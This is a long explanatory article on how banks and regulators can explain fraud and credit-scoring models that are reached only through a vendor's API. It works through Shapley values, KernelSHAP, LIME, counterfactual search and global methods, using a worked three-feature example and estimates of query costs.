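# Explaining fraud and credit models that can only be queried: what regulators and banks require before deployment

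## What can a bank see of a model it reaches only through an API?

Banks use statistical models to judge whether a card payment is fraudulent and whether a loan applicant will repay. Some banks build these models themselves, and others buy them from a company that builds and runs the model for them. The bank then reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which its software sends data about a customer or a payment and receives an answer. With API-only access, the bank can send inputs and read outputs, but it cannot see the model's code, its parameters (the numbers that training on past cases produced) or the training data. The bank is still accountable to its management, its supervisor and the customers it turns away for what it does with the result.

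*Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, singles out three uses of AI in finance: customer-service chatbots, fraud detection, and underwriting, which is the decision whether to lend or insure and on what terms. The paper adds that when nobody can explain a model, it is hard to assess whether it suits its job.

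### One payment and one loan application

Suppose someone pays £480 on a website with a bank's card. The shop's authorisation request reaches the bank through the card network, and the bank has to reply while the buyer waits. The bank's software gathers the model's inputs, called features: the amount, the type of shop, the country, the hour, and the number of payments on that card in the past day. It sends them to the model's provider, which may add features of its own, such as whether the same device has appeared in frauds at other banks. The model turns these features into a score, say 0.91 on a scale where 1 means almost certain fraud. The provider returns the score, perhaps with a reason code or two, which are short standard phrases such as "unusual country for this card".

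The bank then applies its own rule to the score. It might approve transactions that score below 0.70, decline those above 0.95, and hold the rest, including this one at 0.91, for a fraud analyst.

A loan application follows much the same route, usually more slowly. The applicant states her income and the sum she wants. The bank obtains her record from a credit bureau, a company that collects histories of borrowing and repayment, and calculates features such as her credit utilisation (the share of her available credit she is using) and her number of missed payments. Some providers fetch the record themselves, so the bank may never handle those features. The model returns a credit score or an estimated probability that she will default. The bank compares this with a cut-off, applies its own affordability rules, and approves the application, refuses it or passes it to a human underwriter. ECB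 Banking Supervision, the supervisory arm of the European Central Bank, reported from 13 workshops on banks' use of AI that credit models mostly supported a human decision, though banks sometimes automated small retail loans, and that fraud models ran in real time and raised alerts.

In both cases the outcome combines a score from the provider with a rule from the bank, and the bank can fully explain only the rule. If the applicant scored 590 and the cut-off is 600, the bank knows she was refused because her score was below the cut-off, but it cannot fully explain why she scored 590.

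### What usually sits behind the interface

The traditional credit model is the scorecard, a table of points. No missed payments might earn 60 points, one missed payment 35, and two or more 10. Every other feature has a similar row, and the score is the total, which a clerk could work out by hand.

Boosted trees are harder to follow because they add up the results of many small decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is utilisation above 80%? has the applicant missed a payment?) that ends in a number, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A single tree is easy to read, but hundreds are too many to keep in mind at once. A neural network passes the features through successive layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's results and applies a non-linear function to them. It has no parts that can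 be read the way a single tree can.

Tree-based models seem to be the most common choice among machine-learning models. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting, the usual way to train boosted trees, accounted for 32% of all the AI uses that firms reported. Transformers, the neural networks behind modern chatbots, came second at 10%. Those shares cover every kind of use, from marketing to IT. ECB Banking Supervision found in 2025 that banks mainly used models based on decision trees for credit and fraud, but warned against generalising from its small sample. Many lenders probably don't use such models yet. The SME Finance Forum (2026) cites a survey of 1,195 senior decision makers in finance and telecoms by the research firm Forrester and Experian, which sells credit data and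 scores. Just over a third of the organisations had put advanced machine learning into credit risk.

All of these models look alike through an API, because the bank sees only the numbers it sends and the number it gets back, but it can still learn something about the model's type by querying it. In the scorecard above, going from no missed payments to one lowers every applicant's score by the same 25 points (unless the provider rescales the total). In a boosted-tree model, the same change may lower one applicant's score a lot and another's not at all, because its effect depends on the other features. So a bank that tries the change on twenty applicants and sees twenty different drops can rule out a plain scorecard. Twenty equal drops would be weaker evidence for a scorecard, because a more complicated model may happen to produce the same drop for those twenty applicants.

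### Levels of access

Providers differ in how much they share. The first four rows of the table all count as API-only access. "Outsider" means anyone except the provider, including the bank and its consultants. The table applies when the outsider may send test cases as well as real customers' data.

| What the provider supplies | What an outsider can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only (approve or decline) | Which cases pass; which changes to the inputs flip the answer; approval rates for different groups of customers | How close a case was to the line; any effect too small to flip the answer |
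| Numerical score | How far the score moves when an input changes; how well scores rank customers, once the bank knows who repaid or who committed fraud | The effect of features the provider adds; behaviour on cases nobody has tried |
| Score with reason codes | Which factors the provider names; whether changing a named factor moves the score | How the provider picks and orders the codes; how much each factor counted |
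| Explanations computed by the provider | The share of the score that the provider assigns to each feature, possibly including features it added | Whether the calculation is right; often, which reference applicant (the person or group used for comparison) lies behind it |
| Code, parameters and data | The exact calculation behind any score; whether the provider's explanations match it; gaps in the training data | For a large model, a reason that a person can follow |

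The first two rows differ more than they may appear to, because a bank learns much more from each query when the service returns a numerical score than when it returns only a decision. Suppose the service refuses an applicant at an income of £20,000 and approves her at £52,000, with everything else unchanged. A bank that sees only decisions can try £36,000, keep whichever half of the range contains the change, and repeat. Ten such queries narrow the range from £32,000 to about £31, provided the decision changes only once in that range, but they find only one threshold for one applicant. With a numerical score, two queries show how much the extra £32,000 changes her score, and they would do so even if she would be refused at any realistic income.

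Reason codes add the provider's own statements about its model, which a bank can test up to a point. If a code names high credit utilisation, the bank can resubmit the case with lower utilisation and see whether the score improves. An explanation computed by the provider allows more detailed comparison, but the bank must still trust the calculation or find a way to check it from outside.

Banks rarely get the full access in the bottom row for models they buy. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) observe in *Managing explanations*, another paper from the Bank for International Settlements, that providers may be reluctant to explain how a proprietary model works or how they trained it. They also note that large language models remain hard to predict even when anyone can download their parameters. A boosted-tree credit model is far smaller, but a list of its several hundred trees does not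 explain why someone was refused a loan.

### What "explanation" means

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain the output of a model that already exists. The method is model-agnostic if it needs only inputs and outputs, so it works equally well on a scorecard and a neural network. A bank with API-only access can't use methods that need the model's internals. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list three well-known post-hoc techniques. SHAP divides a score among the features, LIME approximates the model near a single case with a simpler model, and a counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision.

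A local explanation covers one output, such as why a particular applicant scored 590. A global explanation describes the model's general behaviour, for example that missed payments weigh more than income across most applicants. The two can differ, since income may matter little overall and still be the reason one application was rejected.

Official bodies use "explainable" and "interpretable" in conflicting ways. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a person can be given reasons for a model's output (the "why"), and interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand its inner workings (the "how"). The same paper notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does the reverse, using explainability for the how, and interpretability for the why and for what the result means to the user. US bank regulators have defined explainability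 as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority refers to how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, give priority to the people affected, who should receive information that is easy enough for them to understand how the outcome came about.

The definition of explainability matters when a bank buys a model. A provider that promises "explainability" might deliver four reason codes, which would meet the OECD's description reasonably well, but a bank examiner wants to know how the inputs produce the score. ECB Banking Supervision also found no uniform understanding of the term among the banks in its workshops.

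The way Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretable" and "explainable" fits API-only access best, because it separates what a bank can attempt from what it cannot. For them, every interpretable model is also explainable, but a model may be explainable without being interpretable. Both are matters of degree, so a supervisor's answer may well be "yes, to a certain extent". A bank benefits from the interpretability of a bought-in model only if it can see inside the model. A scorecard is about as interpretable as a model can be, but a bank that receives only the totals cannot read the points table and has to explain the scorecard from outside, as it would a neural network.

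### Who is asking

Four groups of people want explanations of these models, and they want different things.

A validator, who is independent enough of the model's builders and buyers to check it critically, needs to find out whether the model works as intended on the bank's customers and where it fails. This mostly requires global explanations, along with evidence on outcomes. A bank that keeps scores for two years and compares them with actual defaults can learn a good deal about the model's accuracy without any explanation. It learns less about why the model fails where it does, or whether it will fail next year.

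Public supervisors look at whether a bank understands a model well enough to control it as much as they look at the model itself. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told a UK parliamentary committee that two of the underlying concerns were the complexity and opacity of some models and how well management understands them, perhaps especially when third parties supply them.

A customer who is refused wants to know why, and what would have to be different. This calls for a local explanation, meaning one about a single decision, but a technically complete one may be useless to the customer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual may suit a layperson better. In their example, a mortgage applicant learns that the bank would have approved her if her average debt had been 15% lower.

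A fraud analyst has a queue of alerts and little time for each, and needs to know what looks wrong about a payment and what to check first. A bare reason code can be enough. If the code is "unusual country", the analyst calls to ask whether the cardholder is travelling, and the answer settles the matter even if the code did not exactly reflect the model's calculation. A refused credit applicant needs a more accurate explanation, because she may spend a year paying down debt based on what the bank told her. Yet most existing explainability requirements do not distinguish between audiences, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

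### How common bought-in models are, and how well banks know them

In 2024, the Bank of England and FCA surveyed 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. Third parties had implemented a third of the AI uses these firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, and 34% claimed a complete one. The regulators attributed the lack of complete understanding largely to third-party models. Many firms used explainability methods without claiming to understand their AI fully. Of the firms using AI, 81% used at least one such method, most often feature importance (a general ranking of features) or SHAP.

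The two regulators published the next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, gives the main figures on bought-in AI:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |
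| High-materiality share of all AI systems | – | 16% | 7% |

Materiality is the firm's own rating of how much depends on a system. Multiplying the last two rows shows that bought-in systems of high materiality fell from about 5.6% of all AI systems to about 3.7%. But the total number of high-materiality systems rose, so the number of bought-in ones must have risen even faster. The 53% therefore describes a small group of systems, but their failure would do the most harm.

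The newer survey measures understanding of third-party and internally developed systems separately, while the older one combined them. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed internally, and that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Applying model risk management (the policies and checks that limit the harm from wrong or misused models) to vendor-supplied models was named as a governance difficulty by 54%. Limited transparency was a major constraint on buying third-party AI for 34%.

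The trend needs some caution. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full survey. It also repeats the regulators' warning that changes in respondents and scope limit comparison with earlier years. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems, so the totals include many writing and coding assistants. The 2024 survey also counted a use as third-party if an outside company did most of the development or deployment, which is broader than API-only access.

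Providers' secrecy accounts for only some of the opacity. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 63% of 300 banking executives in 31 countries would consider less transparent AI if it performed better. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored the research.

The euro-area banks sampled by ECB Banking Supervision relied on in-house models for credit and fraud, and used third-party models selectively. At the larger banks, internal centres of competence developed the models. A bank without such a centre has more reason to buy its models, and probably has fewer people who can question the scores they return.

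## How can an explanation be computed from queries alone?

Most methods for explaining a model through an API change an applicant's data, send the changed versions to the provider and compare the scores. They differ in which changes they try and how they turn the scores into an explanation. An invented credit model with three features is enough to show how the main methods work, and readers can check every number by hand.

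### A model with eight answers

An applicant has high credit utilisation (U), missed payments (M) and a short account history (A). The bank compares her with a reference applicant who has low utilisation, no missed payments and a long history. Taking each feature from one or the other gives eight possible applications. The bank sends all eight to the model, which returns a probability of default for each. The bank refuses credit if this probability is 20% or more.

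| Features taken from the applicant | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None (the reference applicant) | 4% | Approve |
| U | 10% | Approve |
| M | 14% | Approve |
| A | 6% | Approve |
| U and M | 30% | Refuse |
| U and A | 14% | Approve |
| M and A | 18% | Approve |
| U, M and A (the applicant herself) | 40% | Refuse |

The applicant's probability is 36 points above the reference applicant's. To find out how much of that gap each feature accounts for, the bank could start with the reference applicant's features and change them to the applicant's one at a time. Changing utilisation first raises the probability from 4% to 10%, or 6 points. Changing it second, after missed payments, raises the probability from 14% to 30%, or 16 points, and changing it last adds 22 points. The effect of utilisation depends on the order because, in this model, high utilisation matters more for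 someone who has also missed payments.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, and the same calculation can divide a score among features. A feature's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over every order in which the features can enter:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

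Here N is the set of all n features, S is a set of features already taken from the applicant, and v(S) is the model's answer for that mixture. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With three features it equals 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S holds one feature and 1/3 when S holds both of the others. The table then gives:

- U: 6/3 + 16/6 + 8/6 + 22/3 = 13.3
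- M: 10/3 + 20/6 + 12/6 + 26/3 = 17.3
- A: 2/3 + 4/6 + 4/6 + 10/3 = 5.3

The three values sum to 36, the whole gap between 40% and 4%, and missed payments are the largest reason.

The calculation also has to divide effects that come from features in combination. Utilisation alone adds 6 points and missed payments alone add 10, but together they add 26, so 10 points appear only when both are present. The Shapley value gives each feature half of those 10 points. It also halves the 2 extra points from each of the other two pairs, and splits the 4 points that appear only when all three features are present into equal thirds. Utilisation therefore gets 6 + 5 + 1 + 1.3, which is 13.3 again.

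Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give an argument for splitting joint effects equally. They consider explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, and show that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The numbers must sum to the score, measured from the starting value. A missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's number must not fall. The paper named the resulting method SHAP.

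### The choice of reference applicant

Those conditions give a unique answer only once the bank has decided what v(S) means, which depends on the reference applicant. Suppose the bank compares the same woman with someone who has also missed payments but has low utilisation and a long history. Switching M now changes nothing, so only the four rows of the table that include M matter. The starting point is 14%. Utilisation adds 16 points if it enters first and 22 if it enters second, for an average of 19. Account history adds 4 or 10, for an average of 7. The values are 19 for U, 0 for M and 7 for A, which sum to 26, the gap between 40% and 14%.

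Her main reason has changed from missed payments to utilisation, although the model and her data are the same. Both sets of numbers are correct. The first explains why she scored worse than someone with a clean record, and the second why she scored worse than someone else who had missed payments. Requiring the reference to be an applicant the bank would approve doesn't determine which one to use, because the bank would approve both.

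Banks more often use a group of reference applicants than a single one. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) showed that the Shapley values against a group are the averages of those against its members, provided the bank fills in missing features by copying them from those members. They used this to calculate confidence intervals, which show how much the values depend on the particular references drawn. In the invented model, if some of the group resemble the first reference applicant and the rest resemble the second, utilisation overtakes missed payments as the main reason once the second kind makes up more than about 17% of the group. A bank that draws its references from all its customers may exceed that share without noticing.

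Which comparison group to use depends on the question. *Do not explain without context* (2021) gives a toy loan model in which wages count in an applicant's favour and savings count against him when he is compared with everyone. The values change when he is compared with people who repaid, and the paper recommends this second comparison for someone who wants to know how to get credit. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) narrows the group further, to applicants in a band of passing scores. It compares each declined applicant with 50 of them (30 in one data set), chosen either at random or for their similarity to the declined applicant. It treats two applicants as similar when the model's trees sort them into the same end points. A bank with API-only access cannot observe this, so it would have to define similarity from the features. The paper points out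 that neither way of choosing follows from the Shapley formula.

The method in the same paper switches related features together. Credit limit, balance and utilisation form one block, because replacing the balance alone could produce an applicant whose utilisation contradicts her balance and limit. Six blocks give 64 combinations for each reference, few enough to calculate the block values exactly. But a large value for this block doesn't show whether a high balance or a low limit is responsible, and in general it does not equal the sum of the values the features would get separately.

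*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) lists three ways to fill in the features that do not come from the applicant. A baseline uses the fixed values of one reference applicant, as above. The marginal option averages over many people's values, whether or not they fit the rest of the application. The conditional option averages only over people who match the applicant on the features already taken from the applicant, which avoids odd combinations but needs a lot of data.

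The conditional option can also credit a feature that the model never uses. In an example from Merrick and Taly, a model recommends every man and no women for a job with a moving company. Every good lifter in their data is a man. For a man who lifts well, the conditional calculation gives sex and lifting ability 0.05 each, because knowing that someone lifts well reveals that he is a man. The marginal calculation gives sex 0.10 and lifting ability 0. The marginal option or a baseline is therefore better for a bank that wants to find out whether a model it bought relies on a particular feature, and both are easy to compute through an API.

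### KernelSHAP: estimating the values from a sample

Three features need eight queries, but twenty features need more than a million for each reference applicant. A provider that can see inside a tree model can use TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm that exploits the structure of the trees. A bank with API-only access usually has to estimate, and the best-known way is KernelSHAP, which also comes from Lundberg and Lee. It relies on the fact that Shapley values are the coefficients of a certain weighted regression:

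$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<n}w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The regression fits a starting value and one coefficient per feature so that, for each set S, the starting value plus the coefficients of the features in S is as close as possible to the model's output. The formula for w would give infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, so KernelSHAP requires an exact fit for both (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). The starting value must equal the reference applicant's score, and the starting value plus all the coefficients must equal the score of the applicant being explained.

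The procedure has four steps:

1. Query the reference applicant and the real applicant. Their scores fix the starting value and the total to divide.
2. Draw sets of features at random, with probabilities proportional to w. Very small and very large sets come up most often, because they have the most influence on the Shapley values.
3. For each set, build an application with those features from the applicant and the rest from the reference, send it, and record the score. With a group of references, do this for each and average the scores.
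4. Fit the regression. Its coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

In the invented model, the six sets of one or two features all have the same weight, 1/3. Suppose the bank saves two queries by leaving out "A" and "U and M". It still knows the effect of adding utilisation first (6 points) and last (22), and the best fit is the midpoint, 14. For missed payments, the two effects are 10 and 26, and the midpoint is 18. Account history gets the remaining 4 of the 36 points. The reasons are in the right order, but the value for account history is more than a point too low. If the bank runs the two missing queries, the midpoint for account history is 6. The three midpoints then sum to 38, which is 2 too many, so the regression subtracts two-thirds of a point from each to give the exact values of 13.3, 17.3 and 5.3.

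### Getting more from each query

Much of the recent research on Shapley values aims to reduce the error for the same number of queries. One older method is to sample in pairs, so that whenever the software queries a set of features, it also queries the complement, meaning all the features left out. The two queries dropped above were such a pair. The method clearly worked, but the general reason was found only recently. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, proved that Shapley values depend only on the difference between the model's answers for each set and its complement. If the invented model returned 5 points more for both "U" and "M and A", all three Shapley values would stay the same. Paired sampling separates these differences from the rest of the model's behaviour, which doesn't affect the Shapley values.

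Another improvement changes which sets the software draws. Leverage SHAP, introduced by Musco and Witter (2024) in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, picks a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random set of that size. Musco and Witter prove a guarantee on how well the regression fits after a number of queries that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. In their experiments, Leverage SHAP had roughly half the error of the KernelSHAP version in the widely used SHAP library.

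A better model of the answers also improves the estimates. KernelSHAP fits a sum of individual feature effects, whereas PolySHAP adds terms for combinations, such as the 10 points that U and M produce only together. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco found that this reduced the error, and proved that KernelSHAP with paired sampling already gives the same estimates as a model with every pairwise term. With pairing, the gain therefore comes from combinations of three or more features. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits boosted trees to the sampled answers, then corrects for the trees' errors. OddSHAP, the method in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, uses trees to find the combinations that matter and fits a regression with only those. With 2,281 queries on a data set with 30 features, its average squared error was about an eighth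 of Leverage SHAP's.

All of these methods decide how to sample before they see any scores. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead uses the earlier answers to choose each new query, picking the one that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. That saved queries but took up to 23 hours of computation for about 2,000 queries. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) combined the idea with pairing and cut the extra computing time by a factor of 233 to 1,634. Averaged over 14 test problems, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 queries, and it sometimes needed about half as many queries as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. It did best on the larger problems, including one on bankruptcy with 64 features. On a credit data set with 20 features, it was usually among the best two or three methods, without a clear lead. The extra computation is worthwhile once a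 query takes about a tenth of a second, which is realistic for a call to an outside provider.

These gains bring an estimate closer to the exact Shapley values for a given reference group, but they don't help in choosing the group. In the invented model, changing the reference group shifted the value for missed payments by 17 points, far more than the error from leaving out a quarter of the queries.

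### LIME: a straight line near the applicant

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, also fits a simple model to answers about altered applicants. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, identify LIME and SHAP as the two post-hoc methods that research on credit scoring studies most. LIME gives most weight to altered applicants who closely resemble the real one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, defined the explanation of an applicant x as

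$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bought-in model is f, and g is a simple model, usually linear. Each z is an altered applicant, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which of the real applicant's features z keeps. The weight π falls as the distance D from the real applicant grows, at a rate that depends on the width σ. The last term, Ω, penalises complicated explanations and in practice limits g to a fixed number of features.

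The software generates altered applicants at random, queries the model for each and computes the weights. It then selects the most useful features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and fits an ordinary weighted regression to those features.

The result for the invented model depends on the width. Suppose LIME queries each of the eight combinations once and halves a combination's weight for each feature switched to the reference applicant's value. The applicant has weight 1 and the reference applicant 1/8. The fitted coefficients are U 15.8, M 19.8 and A 6.4. Missed payments come first, as they did with the Shapley values, but the coefficients sum to 42, although the true gap is 36. The fitted line gives the applicant a default probability of 37.4% instead of 40%, and gives the reference applicant an impossible −4.6%.

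Lundberg and Lee traced such mismatches to LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb. KernelSHAP is in effect LIME with different weights, no penalty term and a requirement that the line fit the two end points exactly. LIME is meant to describe the model close to the real applicant, so a poor fit at the reference applicant is not a serious fault by LIME's own standard. As the width shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach 22, 26 and 10, the drops in her score when she swaps one feature and keeps the other two. As the width grows very large, they approach 13, 17 and 5. A LIME explanation is therefore hard to interpret without the width, just as a Shapley value is without the reference.

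If the model curves sharply even near the applicant, a straight line cannot fit it well at any neighbourhood width. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the line fits the model's outputs at the sampled points and reporting this with the explanation. A bank can do this without further queries because it already has those outputs.

### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the cheapest change that would have got a refused applicant approved:

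$$\min_{x'}\;d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')<0.20\quad\text{and}\quad x'\in\mathcal{C}$$

The function d measures how big or difficult the change is, and C is the set of changes the bank is willing to suggest. Through an API, a bank can begin by changing one feature at a time and try pairs only if no single change works. When a changed application passes, the bank uses repeated halving to find the smallest change that still passes, as with the income threshold earlier. With dozens of features there are too many combinations to test this way, so the software searches at random or keeps modifying the best candidates found so far. A numerical score speeds up the search because it shows whether a rejected application is getting closer to approval, which decisions alone don't show.

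In the invented model, correcting missed payments alone brings the applicant's probability down to 14%, and correcting utilisation alone brings it down to 18%. Both are below 20%, so there are two valid answers. Correcting account history alone leaves her at 30%, so she would still be refused. Correcting both utilisation and missed payments would bring her down to 6%, but she needs only one of the two corrections.

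The choice between the two valid answers depends on conditions that the bank has to write into d and C, because the model's scores do not contain them:

- **The applicant should be able to act on the suggestion.** She can pay down a credit card, but she can't undo a payment she missed last year. Unless the record is wrong, all she can do is wait for it to matter less. Advice about utilisation is more useful to her, even though missed payments had the larger Shapley value against the first reference applicant.
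- **The changed applicant should be plausible.** If the model uses both balance and utilisation, lowering one without the other describes nobody. A search that ignores this may find a combination that the model never met in training, where its score means little.
- **The suggestion should involve few changes.** One change is easier to understand and carry out than five small ones, even if the five add up to a shorter distance.

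Lowering her utilisation leaves the applicant only 2 points below the 20% cut-off. If she takes six months to do so and the provider updates the model during that time, the bank may refuse her again. A bank can guard against this by searching for changes that reach, say, 15% instead of just under 20%. In this example, only the change she cannot make would reach 15% on its own, so the bank would have to suggest a larger cut in utilisation or combine the cut with another change.

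### Methods for the whole model

Validators mostly need global explanations, which come from a different set of methods. **Partial dependence** sets one feature to the same value for everyone in a sample, averages the model's answers, and repeats this for other values. Suppose the sample is ten past applicants with long histories, seven without missed payments and three with them. Their average probability of default is 16% when utilisation is set high for all ten and 7% when it is set low. High utilisation therefore adds 9 percentage points on average, but it adds 6 for the seven applicants without missed payments and 16 for the other three. Plotting a separate line for each applicant would reveal the two groups.

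Partial dependence also creates unlikely applicants, because it assigns every value of a feature to every person. Someone with 5% utilisation, for example, is also scored as if she had 95%. **Accumulated local effects** reduce this problem by changing each person's value only slightly. The bank divides a feature such as utilisation into bands, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each person in a band, it queries the model with her utilisation set to the bottom of the band and again with it set to the top, then averages the differences within the band. Adding up these averages from band to band shows how the score changes across the whole range. The method works poorly in bands that contain few people.

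**Permutation importance** measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature. The bank shuffles one column of its data, such as credit utilisation, among the applicants, queries the model again and checks how much worse the new scores predict who defaulted. Unlike the other methods here, it requires known outcomes. For a loan, that may mean waiting a year or more, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. When two features carry much the same information, shuffling one may reduce accuracy only slightly because the model can still use the other, so both may look unimportant.

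A **surrogate tree** is a short decision tree that the bank trains to imitate the model's answers. It can match the model's decisions and still miss a good part of how the model scores. In the invented model, a tree with two questions ("has she missed payments?" and "is her utilisation high?") reproduces all eight decisions by refusing applicants when both answers are yes and approving them otherwise. The tree omits account history because changing it never moves anyone across the 20% line, but account history adds 10 points to this applicant's probability when the other two features are already included. If the same two questions are used to predict the probabilities instead, the best estimate for an applicant with both problems is 35%, halfway between the model's actual outputs of 30% and 40%.

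A common way to audit a model that outsiders can't examine is to train a surrogate to imitate it and explain the surrogate instead. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) object in *Rule of Thumb* that the explanation can change when the auditor picks a different kind of surrogate. A surrogate also differs from a transparent model that a bank trains on actual repayments. Schwartz and colleagues trained transparent models on repayment data from the US lender Lending Club. They used SHAP to pick the ten most useful features from a boosted-tree model, and simpler models trained on those ten performed about as well as the boosted-tree model. A bank could replace a bought-in model with one of these simpler models, but the replacement would not explain the scores that the bought-in model had already given.

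### Explaining without new queries

The methods that alter applicants' data assume that the bank may send invented cases and that the model treats them like real ones. Rawal and colleagues' method, also named Rule of Thumb, needs only the inputs and outputs the bank already has. It learns one function per feature, and the sum of these functions predicts the model's output. During training, it hides random features so that the remaining ones have to give a reasonable estimate by themselves. A feature's importance is how much knowing its value should change one's estimate of the model's output.

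That is a different question from the one KernelSHAP addresses. For a patient in a diabetes data set, SHAP found that her age of 30 raised the predicted risk, while Rule of Thumb found that it lowered it. Both may be right, since 30-year-olds may tend to get low predictions even if the model's prediction rises slightly when only the age changes. Rule of Thumb can also give weight to a feature that the model does not use but that is correlated with one it does, much like the conditional Shapley values in the hiring example. The method suits a bank that wants to anticipate scores, or whose contract forbids test queries, but it is less suited to finding out which inputs the model responds to.

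### What each method needs

KernelSHAP can run when the provider returns only decisions (1 for refusal, 0 for approval), but the result is coarser. In the invented model, two of the eight applications are refused, and both contain U and M. U and M therefore get a Shapley value of one half each and account history gets zero, so the bank can no longer tell that missed payments weighed more than utilisation.

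| Method | Output needed from the interface | What the bank sends | What else the bank needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Numerical score; decisions give coarser values | Mixtures of the applicant and the reference | One reference applicant or a group |
| LIME | Numerical score; decisions give a rougher fit | Altered versions of the applicant | A distance measure and a width |
| Counterfactual search | Decision; a score makes the search faster | Altered versions of the applicant | A list of acceptable changes and their costs |
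| Partial dependence | Numerical score; decisions give approval rates | A sample of applicants, with one feature set to each value in turn | A representative sample |
| Accumulated local effects | Numerical score | Applicants moved to the edges of their own band | A representative sample with enough people in each band |
| Permutation importance | Score or decision | Applicants with one feature shuffled | A sample with known outcomes |
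| Surrogate tree | Score or decision | Nothing new if past answers are plentiful | Past inputs and outputs, with some held back to test fidelity |
| Rule of Thumb | Score or decision | Nothing new | Past inputs and outputs |

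## What does API-only access take away?

Eight queries were enough to explain the invented model exactly, because it has three features, returns a precise probability and gives the same answer every time. A model that a bank buys may have thirty features, and its provider may charge for every call, round the score, supplement it with the provider's own data or change it without notice. Each of these limits damages explanations differently, and most have a partial remedy.

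### The query budget

Exact Shapley values for 30 features require the model's output for 2^30 combinations of features, more than a billion, for each reference applicant. KernelSHAP samples combinations instead. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the default sample is twice the number of features plus 2,048, or 2,108 combinations here. The software fills in the missing features from each reference applicant in turn, so explaining one decision with 100 reference applicants takes 210,800 calls. The table's speed of 50 calls a second and price of one cent a call are invented.

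| Calculation for one decision | Calls | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations, one reference applicant | 1,073,741,824 | 249 days | $10.7 million |
| Default sample, 100 reference applicants | 210,800 | 70 minutes | $2,108 |
| Default sample, 10 typical profiles | 21,080 | 7 minutes | $211 |
| Six blocks of related features, 100 reference applicants | 6,400 | 2 minutes | $64 |
| Default sample, one reference applicant | 2,108 | 42 seconds | $21 |

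With 100 reference applicants and the default sample, the bank could explain about 20 decisions a day. It might still misread the results, because since version 0.47.0 the library has kept only the ten strongest features by default, so at least twenty of the thirty get a value of zero even if the model uses them. The library also contains several algorithms with different settings, and Rawal and colleagues, who worked largely with language models, give SHAP's default as 500 calls per explanation.

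Researchers can mostly ignore this cost because they run the models on their own machines. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained 9,000 credit cases with ten features each, using 100 reference rows and 1,024 feature combinations per case. This took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. The same work, roughly 920 million evaluations, would take seven months and cost $9.2 million through the hypothetical API.

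Using a single reference applicant cuts the bill by 99%, and the SHAP documentation suggests doing so for larger problems. But the bank then loses the comparison with a population and has no sign that a different reference would have given a different answer. In the invented model, changing the reference changed the main reason from missed payments to utilisation. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a simple linear model's SHAP values changed drastically when 100 random reference points replaced a single point of all zeros.

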